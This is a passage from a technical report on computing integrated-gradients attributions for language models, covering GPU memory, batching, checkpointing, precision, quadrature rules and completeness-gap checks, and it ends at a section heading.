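Splitting does not change the attribution, apart from rounding. Write $g_k$ for the gradient at step $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight in the sum, which is $1/m$ when all steps count equally. If $B_1, \dots, B_r$ are the batches, then

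$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g_k = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \; \sum_{k \in B_j} w_k\, g_k$$

Each $g_k$ depends only on its own point on the path, because a transformer processes the sequences in a batch independently. The program can therefore process one batch, add its weighted gradients to a running total, and free the activations before starting the next. The weights $w_k$ must be those for the full sum over $m$ steps. Averaging within each batch and then averaging the batch averages would give the wrong result if the last batch were smaller than the others.

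Computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *IG-Lens* (2026), which applies integrated gradients between a model's layers, found in a controlled test that changing the order of 32-bit sums produced differences of about $10^{-7}$. The differences are much larger in 16-bit arithmetic, and changing the batch size may also change the order of additions inside the model.

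The running total is small, at about 4.1 million numbers for the example text, or 16 MB at 32 bits each. If the user wants one signed score per token, the program can multiply each gradient by $x - x'$ and immediately add up the $d$ results for each token, so that it keeps only 1,000 numbers per target. This helps when 200 targets share their forward passes, because 200 full totals would take 3.3 GB. Scores based on vector length need the full totals, because the length of a sum differs from the sum of the lengths.

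On an 80 GB GPU, the 20% margin and the weights leave 48 GB for the steps. At 5 GB each, nine steps fit in a batch, so 50 steps take six batches. Splitting them up adds little time for a text of this length. A 40-token prompt benefits more from large batches, but each step stores only about 0.2 GB, so all 50 fit in one batch.

### Recomputing activations

Splitting can't help when a single step is too large for memory. In the example model, a text of 32,000 tokens would require storing 143 GB of activations per step. The usual solution is checkpointing, where the program stores only some activations and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) applied this idea, which came from earlier work on automatic differentiation, to general deep neural networks.

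In the common form of gradient checkpointing, the program stores the input of every layer and discards the values computed inside it. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again from its stored input, computes the gradient, and frees the memory. For 1,000 tokens, the 32 stored inputs take 0.26 GB at 2 bytes per number, and the values inside one layer take up to 0.14 GB. The total is 0.4 GB, compared with 4.5 GB without checkpointing. For 32,000 tokens, the total with checkpointing is about 13 GB.

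According to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a network of $n$ layers needs the least memory when checkpoints divide it into $\sqrt{n}$ segments. This assumes that a layer's input takes about as much memory as the activations inside the layer, but in a transformer layer those activations take up to 17 times as much. In the example, six segments would need about 0.9 GB, more than storing every layer's input would.

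Checkpointing adds one forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30–40% more time in training, close to the expected 33%, because the extra pass adds $2N$ FLOP per token to the usual $6N$. IG without checkpointing takes only $4N$, so the extra pass adds 50%. In the example, the memory saved doesn't justify the extra computation. With checkpointing, all 50 steps would fit in one batch of about 20 GB, plus weights and logits, but six batches without it give the same result with a third less arithmetic.

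Checkpointing leaves the attribution unchanged. *Optimal checkpointing for heterogeneous chains* (2019), a paper on finding the schedule with the least recomputation under a memory limit, states that checkpointing gives exactly the same results with some extra computation.

A program can also recompute only part of the model. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation* describes software that recomputes a chosen number of layers, just enough for the model to fit in memory. PyTorch's selective version stores the results of matrix multiplications, which take a lot of computation, and recomputes operations that act on one number at a time, which take little. On a transformer, recomputing only those simpler operations halved the memory for activations. In a Llama-type feed-forward block, for instance, the output of the nonlinear function can be recomputed from its stored input with little arithmetic.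 Not storing that output reduces the 30 bytes to 23.

### Attention without the full matrix

The example left out the attention matrices, which would have more than doubled its activation memory. With 32 heads and 1,000 tokens, the second term in Korthikanti and colleagues' formula is 39, which adds 5.1 GB to the 4.5 GB. IG doesn't use dropout, so it needs to store only the attention weights from these matrices, which take 2.0 GB. That memory grows with the square of the text length, so 10,000 tokens would need 205 GB for a single step.

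*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a kernel that avoids storing the matrix by processing queries, keys and values in small blocks that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. *DART* (2026) explains that the kernel stores only the attention output and one number per query, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. In the backward pass, the kernel recomputes each block of scores from the stored queries and keys, then uses that number to convert them to attention weights. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the text length. In the example, the per-query numbers take about 4 MB.

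The recomputation adds one matrix multiplication to the backward pass, but the kernel is usually faster. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the original kernel's backward pass ran two to four times as fast as standard attention, because it moved less data to and from the GPU's main memory.

### Computing only the needed logits

The 0.5 GB of logits is also avoidable. Explaining one token requires the logits at one position, which take 0.5 MB. If the text includes a 200-token answer and the target is its summed log-probability, the program needs the logits at 200 positions, which take about 0.1 GB. It selects the vectors at those positions before multiplying by the last matrix, which also saves time.

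A carelessly written program can use more than the 0.5 GB. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) counts the softmax probabilities as a second array of the same size. Both arrays are in memory near the start of the backward pass, when the stored activations take up the most space.

Checkpointing does little to reduce the peak memory needed for logits. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports that the 32-bit loss calculation was the memory bottleneck when training a small language model on a 24 GB GPU, and that checkpointing it didn't help because the backward pass rebuilt the logits at the same peak size. Smaller batches do help. *STRIDE* (2026), which traces a model's behaviour to its training data, cut peak memory nearly tenfold by combining smaller batches with the removal of padding and a loss calculation that makes no intermediate copies.

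### Dividing the model between GPUs

When the weights alone are too large for one GPU, the model has to be split across several. Tensor parallelism does this by splitting the matrices within each layer. With $t$ GPUs, the 34 bytes fall to $10 + 24/t$ on each one, because every GPU still keeps its own copy of some activations. Korthikanti and colleagues added sequence parallelism, which divides those remaining activations by token position and reduces the figure to $34/t$. With eight GPUs, the example's 4.5 GB becomes 1.7 GB per GPU with tensor parallelism alone and 0.6 GB with both.

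The GPUs have to exchange results within every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Fujii and colleagues warn that splitting the matrices too finely makes the multiplications small and inefficient, and that communication slows further when the GPUs are in different machines.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, which requires less communication. With one IG step at a time, each GPU stores activations only for its own layers, but most GPUs are idle at any given moment. Sending several steps through in succession keeps them busy, but the first GPU then has to store activations for several steps at once, which can cancel its memory saving.

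A model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 140 GB for weights and up to 22 GB for activations in one step on 1,000 tokens. That is too much for two 80 GB GPUs. Checkpointing reduces the activations to 1.6 GB, and the new total of about 142 GB would fit in theory. It would still exceed the 80% margin, so three GPUs would be safer.

### Quantized weights

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the example model's weights take 4 GB instead of 16 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors used to convert them back. The software usually converts each matrix to 16 bits just before using it, and the activations stay in 16-bit format, so they still take 4.5 GB per step. The 32-bit logits also take as much memory as before.

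Quantization reduces the memory for a single step from 21 GB to 9 GB, which could let the analysis run on a smaller GPU. If 50 steps run together, it saves the same 12 GB out of 264 GB. Converting the quantized weights also takes time in every forward and backward pass. Text generation often recovers this time by reading fewer bytes, but IG on a long text recovers little because its speed is limited by arithmetic.

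Gradients with respect to the embeddings pass through quantized weights normally, since the weights are constants. The resulting scores apply to the quantized model, whose answers may differ from the original's. Quantizing activations causes a more serious problem because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Its true derivative would make the gradient zero, so the software has to substitute an artificial one.

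### Small gradients in 16-bit arithmetic

The two common 16-bit formats can each distort gradients in a different way. Float16 rounds numbers much smaller than $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero. A backward pass multiplies many derivatives together, so some gradients can fall below this limit. Multiplying the target by a constant such as 1,024 before the backward pass keeps more gradients above the limit. Dividing the gradients by the same constant afterwards, in 32-bit arithmetic, restores their original scale.

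Bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but has only two to three significant decimal digits. Adding 1 to 256 in this format gives 256. A running total of gradients can lose small contributions in the same way, so IG should keep the total in 32-bit precision. Fujii and colleagues assume 32-bit accumulation in training for the same reason.

The softmax is also sensitive to rounding. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - P$, where $P$ is the token's probability. When $P$ is 0.999, the derivative is 0.001, but bfloat16 rounds 0.999 to 1, which makes the derivative zero. Computing the softmax in 32-bit precision avoids this, which is why the logits in the example take 4 bytes each.

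Rounding also affects the points on the path. Near 1, adjacent bfloat16 numbers differ by roughly 0.4 to 0.8%. With a baseline of zeros and 300 steps, an embedding entry changes by about 0.33% between the last two points, so both values often round to the same number. Adding steps cannot remove such errors. Running the entire model in 32-bit precision would reduce them, but it would slow the arithmetic and about double the memory, to 32 GB for the example's weights and up to 9 GB of activations per step.

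## Riemann sums and Gauss–Legendre quadrature

The accuracy of an IG score depends on both the number of steps and where they lie on the path. For $F = xy$, the evenly spaced sum with 50 steps gave a total of 6.12, when the true change was 6. A single gradient at the halfway point $(1, 1.5)$ gives exactly 6. The gradient there is $(1.5, 1)$, so the scores are $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass wherever it lies, so a better quadrature rule can reach the same accuracy with fewer steps and less computation.

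### Five rules for placing the points

A quadrature rule consists of points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$. The program uses the same points and weights for every input number:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \sum_k w_k\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding these estimates over all $i$ gives $\sum_k w_k\, h(\alpha_k)$, where $h(\alpha) = g'(\alpha)$ is the slope of the target along the path. The exact integral of $h$ is the change in the target, $g(1) - g(0)$, so the completeness gap is the rule's error in integrating the single curve $h$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves this for evenly spaced sums. Each input number also has its own curve, and errors on those curves can cancel in the total.

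Four of the rules divide the path into $m$ equal intervals. The left Riemann sum uses the gradient at the start of each interval, the right sum uses the one at the end, and the midpoint rule uses the one in the middle. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right sums, so it needs $m + 1$ gradients and gives half weight to the two ends of the path. Gauss–Legendre quadrature spaces its $m$ points unevenly and gives them unequal weights. With four intervals or points, the rules look like this:

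| Rule | Points | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.25 each |
| Right | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 each |
| Midpoint | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.25 each |
| Trapezoid | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.069, 0.330, 0.670, 0.931 | 0.174, 0.326, 0.326, 0.174 |

The formula at the start of this report used the right sum.

### How fast the error shrinks

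On an interval that starts at $a$ and has width $1/m$, a smooth curve $h(\alpha)$ is close to $h(a) + (\alpha - a)\,h'(a)$. The left sum keeps the first term and drops the second, whose integral over the interval is $h'(a)/(2m^2)$. The dropped terms add up to about $(h(1) - h(0))/(2m)$ over all $m$ intervals. The right sum errs by about the same amount in the other direction. In the $xy$ example, $h(\alpha) = 12\alpha$, which gives the $6/m$ found earlier.

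The midpoint rule evaluates $h$ at the center of each interval, so the errors due to the slope of $h$ on either side cancel. Only the curvature of $h$ contributes to its error. The trapezoid rule cancels the slope error by averaging the left and right Riemann sums, in which that error has opposite signs.

| Rule | Estimate minus true integral, for smooth $h$ | Effect of doubling $m$ |
|---|---|---|
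| Left | about $-\dfrac{h(1)-h(0)}{2m}$ | error halves |
| Right | about $+\dfrac{h(1)-h(0)}{2m}$ | error halves |
| Midpoint | about $-\dfrac{h'(1)-h'(0)}{24m^2}$ | error falls to a quarter |
| Trapezoid | about $+\dfrac{h'(1)-h'(0)}{12m^2}$ | error falls to a quarter |
| Gauss–Legendre | $-\dfrac{(m!)^4}{(2m+1)\,((2m)!)^3}\,h^{(2m)}(\xi)$ | error typically falls far more |

In the last row, $h^{(2m)}(\xi)$ is the derivative of order $2m$ at some point $\xi$ on the path. The factor in front of it shrinks fast as points are added and is already $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$ for four points, so the rule is very accurate unless the high-order derivatives are enormous.

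### Why Gauss–Legendre is exact up to degree $2m-1$

The derivative of order $2m$ is zero for any polynomial of degree $2m - 1$ or less, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature with $m$ points integrates such a polynomial exactly. This is plausible because the rule has $2m$ free parameters ($m$ points and $m$ weights), which matches the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree $2m - 1$.

The proof uses the Legendre polynomial $P_m$ of degree $m$, shifted to the interval from 0 to 1. The product of $P_m$ and any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero over this interval. The rule's $m$ points are the roots of $P_m$, and its weights make it exact for polynomials up to degree $m - 1$. Such weights exist for any $m$ distinct points.

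Now take any polynomial $p$ of degree at most $2m - 1$ and divide it by $P_m$:

$$p = q\,P_m + r$$

The quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$ both have degree at most $m - 1$. The product $q\,P_m$ integrates to zero, so $p$ and $r$ have the same integral. At the chosen points $P_m$ is zero, so $p$ and $r$ also have the same values there. Hence

$$\sum_k w_k\, p(\alpha_k) = \sum_k w_k\, r(\alpha_k) = \int_0^1 r\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 p\, d\alpha$$

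For $m = 2$ the polynomial is $6\alpha^2 - 6\alpha + 1$, with roots 0.211 and 0.789, and both weights are 0.5. The estimate for $\alpha^3$ is $(0.211^3 + 0.789^3)/2 = 0.25$, which is exact, while the two-point midpoint rule gives 0.219. For $\alpha^4$ the Gauss–Legendre estimate is 0.194 instead of 0.2. The $m$-point rule cannot be exact for every polynomial of degree $2m$, because $P_m^2$ has that degree and is zero at every point of the rule, but its integral is positive.

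### A steep curve and a gentle one

A target on a neural network's path is not a low-degree polynomial, and it may change suddenly. Suppose it follows the logistic function

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(\alpha - 0.2)}}$$

This curve rises from 0.018 at the baseline to almost exactly 1 at the real input, a change of 0.982. Most of the rise happens between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. Its slope $h$ has a narrow peak of 5 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and is close to zero over the second half of the path.

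The right sum with four intervals averages $h(0.25) = 3.932$, $h(0.5) = 0.049$ and two values near zero, which gives 0.995. The four Gauss–Legendre points include one on either side of the peak, at 0.069 and 0.330, where $h$ is only about 1.27 and 1.29, so the result, 0.642, is 35% too low.

The last column shows the same calculation with a slope of 2 instead of 20. That curve rises gently from 0.401 to 0.832, a change of 0.4307.

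| Rule | Slope 20, $m=4$ | Slope 20, $m=10$ | Slope 20, $m=20$ | Slope 2, $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.084 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.4529 |
| Right | 0.995 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.4026 |
| Midpoint | 0.889 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.4322 |
| Trapezoid | 1.040 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.4278 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.642 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.4307 |
| True change | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.4307 |

On the gentle curve, Gauss–Legendre quadrature with four points has an error of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which the midpoint rule would need roughly 270 points to match. On the steep curve, Gauss–Legendre is the least accurate rule with four points but the most accurate with twenty, when its error is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0007 for the midpoint rule.

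The error formula explains the reversal. With four points, the error depends on the eighth derivative of $h$, which grows with the ninth power of the slope. Making the curve ten times as steep makes this derivative a billion times as large, and the small constant in the formula no longer keeps the error small. The spacing also contributes, because Gauss–Legendre points cluster towards the ends of the path, leaving gaps near the middle about one and a half times as wide as those between evenly spaced points. They are denser than evenly spaced points only in roughly the first and last 11% of the path.

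The right Riemann sum has a smaller error with four intervals than with ten because one of its four points happens to fall at a height on the peak that brings the sum close to the integral. A small error at one value of $m$ can therefore be a coincidence.

### What this means for a language model's output

The steep curve is a token's probability when the model has two candidate tokens and the difference between their logits rises linearly from −4 to 16. How hard the integral is to approximate depends on the target. If the target were the logit difference itself, $h$ would be 20 everywhere, and any of the one-point rules would give the exact answer.

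With the log-probability as target, $h$ is close to 20 at the start of the path and drops to almost zero around $\alpha = 0.2$. The true change in log-probability is 4.018. With four intervals, the left sum gives 6.267 and the right sum 1.357, errors of 56% and 66%, because each sum includes $h$ at only one end of the path and the two values differ greatly. The trapezoid and midpoint rules both come within about 5%, and four Gauss–Legendre points within 8%. One-sided sums are therefore a poor choice for a log-probability that levels off as the model becomes certain.

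In a real model many logits change at once, and the user does not know in advance where the output will change or how sharply. No rule is reliable if the change fits between two adjacent points. With a slope of 200 in the example, most of the rise occurs within about 2% of the path. The true change is 1, but twenty midpoints give 0.13 and twenty Gauss–Legendre points give 0.31. The trapezoid rule with twenty intervals gives 2.50 because one of its points lands exactly on the peak of the gradient.

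Gauss–Legendre is a good choice when several points fall within the steepest part of the curve. With fewer points there, the midpoint and trapezoid rules are usually less inaccurate, though their accuracy depends on where the points happen to fall. The number of steps a given prompt needs has to be measured.

### A comparison on real networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compared three of the rules against exact IG scores on image classifiers built from piecewise-linear operations such as ReLU. A straight path through the input space of such a network divides into segments on which the network is linear and its gradient is constant. Their algorithm finds the endpoints of these segments, takes one gradient per segment, and weights it by the segment's length. The sum of the weighted gradients is the exact integral, apart from rounding.

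Researchers counted how many samples each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact scores for three networks trained on CIFAR10 images. Some images gave a good result with five samples but a very poor one with four or six, so the researchers also required the error to stay below 5% when they added one to five more samples.

| Network | Pieces for exact IG | Left | Right | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
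| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. For a typical image, the trapezoid rule needed 20–40% fewer samples, and Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it over the left sum. Switching takes only one extra gradient, since the two rules differ only at the ends of the path. In every network, though, the trapezoid rule was less accurate than the one-sided sums on some images. The error orders for smooth curves do not apply here, because the gradient of a piecewise-linear network jumps from one piece to the next.

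The exact method does not apply to language models. Attention and layer normalization are not piecewise linear, so a transformer's path cannot be divided into pieces with constant gradients. Even where the method works, the large network required about 14,000 gradients per image.

### Random points

Expected Gradients, a variant of IG, draws both the baseline and the position $\alpha$ at random and averages the results. The typical error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many points. On the steep logistic curve, 512 random positions would leave a typical error of 0.07, a hundred times the error from 20 midpoints.

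*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of calculation to a classifier built from the language model SmolLM3-3B. The target was the model's uncertainty about an answer, measured from 0 to 1. On four synthetic questions, each with one matched baseline prompt, random sampling left a median completeness gap of 0.014. With IG, a dense set of points and 32-bit arithmetic, the largest gap was about 0.00001. These three changes were made together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regular spacing.

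### Reusing points when $m$ grows

A user who finds the result too inaccurate will want to add steps without wasting the ones already computed. The left, right and trapezoid rules allow this when $m$ doubles, because every old point is also a point of the new rule. Only the gaps between them need new gradients. For the right sum,

$$R_{2m} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_m + \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} h\!\left(\frac{2k-1}{2m}\right)$$

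When the number of intervals doubles, the new points are the midpoints of the old intervals. All the old weights halve, so the program can scale its running total instead of storing the individual gradients. The same update works separately for every input number. For the trapezoid rule, the new estimate is the average of the old trapezoid and midpoint estimates. In the steep example, the trapezoid and midpoint estimates for four intervals, 1.040 and 0.889, average to 0.964, which is the trapezoid estimate for eight intervals.

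With the midpoint rule, gradients already computed can be reused when the number of intervals $m$ triples, because each old midpoint is also the midpoint of a new interval, but none can be reused when $m$ doubles. Randomly sampled points can always be kept when more are added.

Gauss–Legendre rules of different sizes generally share no points, except that every rule with an odd $m$ includes the centre of the path. Going from 50 to 100 points therefore takes 100 new gradients, compared with 50 for the right sum. A user who starts small and keeps doubling $m$ with Gauss–Legendre computes almost twice as many gradients in total as the final rule uses. The extra accuracy can easily outweigh this on a smooth curve, but it may not on a steep one.

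Two related rules keep much of the accuracy and allow earlier gradients to be reused. Gauss–Kronrod rules add $m + 1$ points to an existing set of $m$ Gauss–Legendre points, and the difference between the two estimates indicates the error. Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature places its points at $(1 - \cos(k\pi/m))/2$ for $k = 0, \dots, m$, so doubling $m$ keeps them all. In both rules, adding points changes the weights of the earlier points by different factors, so the program has to store the gradient from each step separately. If it needs only one signed score per token, it stores 1,000 numbers per step for a 1,000-token prompt.

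### Fixed points chosen in advance: RiemannOpt

If we know where a path is steep, we can put more of the points there. In the logistic example with slope 20, four equally weighted midpoints between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.4$ give 0.967, even though none of them cover the remaining 60% of the path. Four midpoints over the whole path gave 0.889.

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, developed a method called RiemannOpt that chooses such points automatically. It starts from the error of the left sum, now with intervals of unequal width:

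$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |h'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2$$

The sum is an approximate upper limit on the total error, since it adds up the errors of all intervals as if none cancelled. An interval contributes more if it is wider or if the gradient changes faster within it. With many points, the limit is smallest when the spacing is proportional to $1/\sqrt{|h'|}$, so the points should be 10 times as close together where the gradient changes 100 times as fast.

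To estimate $|h'|$, Swain and Singhi computed gradients at 128 evenly spaced points for each of 200 images. For each pair of neighbouring points, they averaged the absolute change in gradient over all pixels and images. They then searched numerically for the points that minimised the error bound and used those points for about 40,000 other images. The preparation takes about as much computation as explaining the 200 images, so it is worthwhile only when there are many inputs to explain.

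Tests of the method used the image classifier InceptionV3 and measured the completeness gap relative to the true change in the target. The last two columns show results for Blur IG, a variant whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one.

| Points | IG, even spacing | IG, RiemannOpt | Blur IG, even spacing | Blur IG, RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 |
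| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 |

The paper's largest reported saving, fourfold, was for Blur IG, which was as accurate with 16 chosen points as with 64 evenly spaced ones. For plain IG, 16 chosen points were nearly as accurate as 32 evenly spaced ones, a saving of about half. The advantage disappeared at 128 points.

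The method assumes that the gradient changes in roughly the same place for every input. On InceptionV3, that place was around $\alpha = 0.1$ for plain IG, where an image fading in from black becomes bright enough for the model to classify. The location may vary more between prompts of different lengths and subjects, and the points would have to be prepared again for each model, baseline and type of target.

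### Points fitted to each input: Integrated Decision Gradients

In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) place the points separately for each input. They first run forward passes at evenly spaced positions to measure the target logit, then distribute the gradient steps among the intervals in proportion to how much the logit rises in each. For one image, 31 of 50 steps fell between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, where the target logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

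This adaptive sampling was designed for a new attribution method, Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), which multiplies every gradient by the slope of the target at that point, so gradients from flat parts of the path count for little. In the paper's example, 50 adaptive steps gave attributions as good as 600 even steps. But the recommended setup uses as many mapping passes as gradient steps, which adds 50 forward passes. By the FLOP count used here, the total equals 75 ordinary steps, so the saving is about eightfold.

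IDG does not produce IG scores, so this saving does not apply to IG. Walker and colleagues argue that IDG keeps IG's formal properties, including completeness, when the target never decreases along the path. But by the chain rule, the scores they define sum to $\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\, d\alpha$. For the logistic curve with slope 20, this sum is 3.33, while the target changes by 0.982.

Walker and colleagues call the effect of adaptive sampling on plain IG minor. They inserted or deleted the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measured how the output of ResNet101, an image classifier, changed. Adaptive sampling raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.532 (higher is better) and lowered the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.146 (lower is better). Both scores depend on how the method ranks the pixels, so they don't measure how accurately it computed the integral.

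This kind of adaptive sampling can make IG scores less accurate when individual inputs have large effects that cancel. If one word raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, the target stays flat, so the method would put few or no points there and both words' scores would be less accurate. RiemannOpt avoids this problem because it measures changes in each input's gradient without regard to sign.

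All of these savings were measured on image classifiers, and neither paper tested a language model. Achara and colleagues used more points to recompute the integrals for 5 of 128 baseline prompts on SmolLM3-3B, but they did not change how the points were placed.

### Which paths can run in batches

The five standard rules and RiemannOpt all fix their points before the run, so the program can compute all the interpolated embeddings at once and run as many steps together as memory allows. Adaptive sampling needs two rounds, with the mapping passes batched in the first and the gradient steps in the second.

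Other methods choose the path as they go. Guided IG, a variant that steers around regions with large gradients, uses the gradient at each point to choose the next point. Each step needs the gradient from the previous one, so the steps have to run one after another.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, timed IG and Guided IG on ResNet101 with an Nvidia A100 GPU. IG took 1.6 milliseconds per step in batches of 64, and Guided IG took 31.7, about 20 times as long. At the 200 steps per image used in their main experiments, IG would take 0.3 seconds and Guided IG 6.3 seconds.

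The ratio would probably be smaller for a large language model on a single GPU, where batching saves little time on long texts. It would be large again with many processors. In the earlier example with 50 processors, a path in which each step depends on the previous gradient would take 1.9 seconds instead of 0.04, because 49 processors would be idle.

Adaptive sampling has another drawback when a user explains many answer tokens separately. One set of mapping passes serves all the tokens, but if the program then picks different points for each token, the gradient steps can no longer share forward passes, which loses the saving of almost half that sharing provides.

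## Choosing the number of steps and checking the completeness gap

The most common advice on the number of steps comes from the 2017 paper that introduced IG, in which Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that "somewhere between 20 and 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral (within 5%)". They didn't define the 5%, but it most likely refers to the error in the sum of the scores, because they went on to recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the target and raising $m$ if they don't. In the $xy$ example, where the sum is off by $6/m$, 20 steps leave an error of exactly 5% and 300 steps leave about 0.3%.

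In the same paper, Sundararajan and colleagues used more steps for the application closest to a language model, a translation system based on LSTMs, an older type of network for text. They took 100 to 1,000 steps to explain each output token because the network was highly nonlinear.

### Step counts in recent work

Recent papers on language models use from a few steps to thousands. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is at the low end. It compares attributions on prompts where a model makes a decision with those on prompts where it reports on itself. The table also includes four papers discussed earlier.

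| Work | Steps | What receives the scores |
|---|---|---|
| *IG-Lens* | 4, in an example on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Layers |
| *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* | 7 | Internal components |
| *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* | 16 | Tokens of the generated reasoning |
| *Jacobian Scopes* | 20 | Input tokens |
| Achara and colleagues | 512, or 2,048 for a few baselines | Input tokens |

Five papers are too few to show what is typical, and the first two don't score input tokens. Captum uses 50 steps by default and returns the completeness gap only on request. According to the Captum FAQ, using fewer steps can save memory but may make the approximation worse. Splitting the steps into batches saves memory without that risk.

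The user can calculate the required number of steps in advance only for special architectures. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* builds a graph network entirely from linear operations and squaring, so the gradient along the path is a polynomial. With $L$ blocks its degree is at most $2^L - 1$, so $2^{L-1}$ Gauss–Legendre points give the exact scores, or four points for three blocks. A transformer's attention and normalization aren't polynomials. Even if they were, the formula would require about two billion points for 32 blocks. The user of a language model therefore has to try a number of steps and check the result.

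### What the gap measures

Write $A_i$ for the computed score of input $i$. The absolute gap $\delta$ and the relative gap $\rho$ are

$$\delta = \sum_i A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{|\delta|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}$$

The absolute gap has the same units as the target, such as logits or log-probability. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, uses the relative gap as a percentage.

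Each computed score is the exact score plus an error, $A_i = \mathrm{IG}_i + \varepsilon_i$. By completeness the exact scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the gap is the sum of the errors:

$$\delta = \sum_i \varepsilon_i$$

The gap is also the quadrature rule's error in integrating $h$, the slope of the target along the path.

A large gap therefore proves that some scores are wrong. If a prompt has $n$ tokens, at least one token's score is off by $|\delta|/n$ or more. Scores can also be wrong when the gap is small, because errors with opposite signs can cancel in the sum.

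Checking the gap takes two forward passes, one at the input and one at the baseline. Each takes about $2N$ FLOP per token, so together they use as much compute as one step and add 2% to a 50-step run. The trapezoid rule already has a step at each end of the path, so its check takes no extra passes. If 200 separate targets share a baseline, the same two passes provide the end values for all of them.

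### Errors that cancel

Suppose two tokens have exact scores of 0.4 and 0.6. If the computed scores are 0.7 and 0.3, the errors are +0.3 and −0.3, the gap is zero, and the wrong token ranks first. A simple function that does this is

$$F(x, y) = -0.8x + 1.8y + 1.2\,(x^2 - y^2)$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. On the straight line $x = y = \alpha$ the squares cancel and $F = \alpha$, so the target rises steadily from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $-0.8 + 2.4\alpha$, which averages 0.4. The right sum with four steps uses the values −0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, whose average is 0.7. The derivative with respect to $y$ is $1.8 - 2.4\alpha$, which averages 0.6, but the four steps give 0.3. The two derivatives add up to 1 at every point, so the gap is zero for any number of steps.

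Errors can also cancel along the path. Each step begins with a forward pass, so the program already has the target's value there and can compare it with the gradients between neighbouring points. On the earlier logistic curve with slope 20, the trapezoid rule with four intervals has a gap of 0.058, or 6% of the change:

| Interval | Estimated change | True change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.536 | 0.713 | −0.177 |
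| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.266 | +0.231 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.002 | +0.004 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The first two errors are three to four times as large as the gap, so the path needs more points before 0.5. This comparison takes no extra passes, but it can't detect errors that cancel between tokens. In the two-token example, the estimated change is correct in every interval.

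The opposite can also happen, with a stable ranking and a large gap. When Achara and colleagues ran Expected Gradients, the random-sampling variant of IG, on their four synthetic questions, they compared runs with different numbers of samples for three kinds of baseline. These are the medians:

| Baseline | Rank correlation between runs | Relative difference between score vectors | Absolute gap |
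|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts from the training data | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.065 |
| A matching prompt without the key fact | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Zero embeddings | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.643 |

With zero embeddings, the order of the tokens hardly changed between runs, although the completeness gap was almost two thirds of the target's range of 0 to 1. So a stable ranking doesn't show that the scores are accurate. It may be enough for a user who only wants a list of important words, but a stable ranking can also be wrong, as it would be between four and eight steps in the two-token example.

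These token rankings used vector lengths, so Achara and colleagues calculated the gap from the signed scores instead.

### When the relative gap misleads
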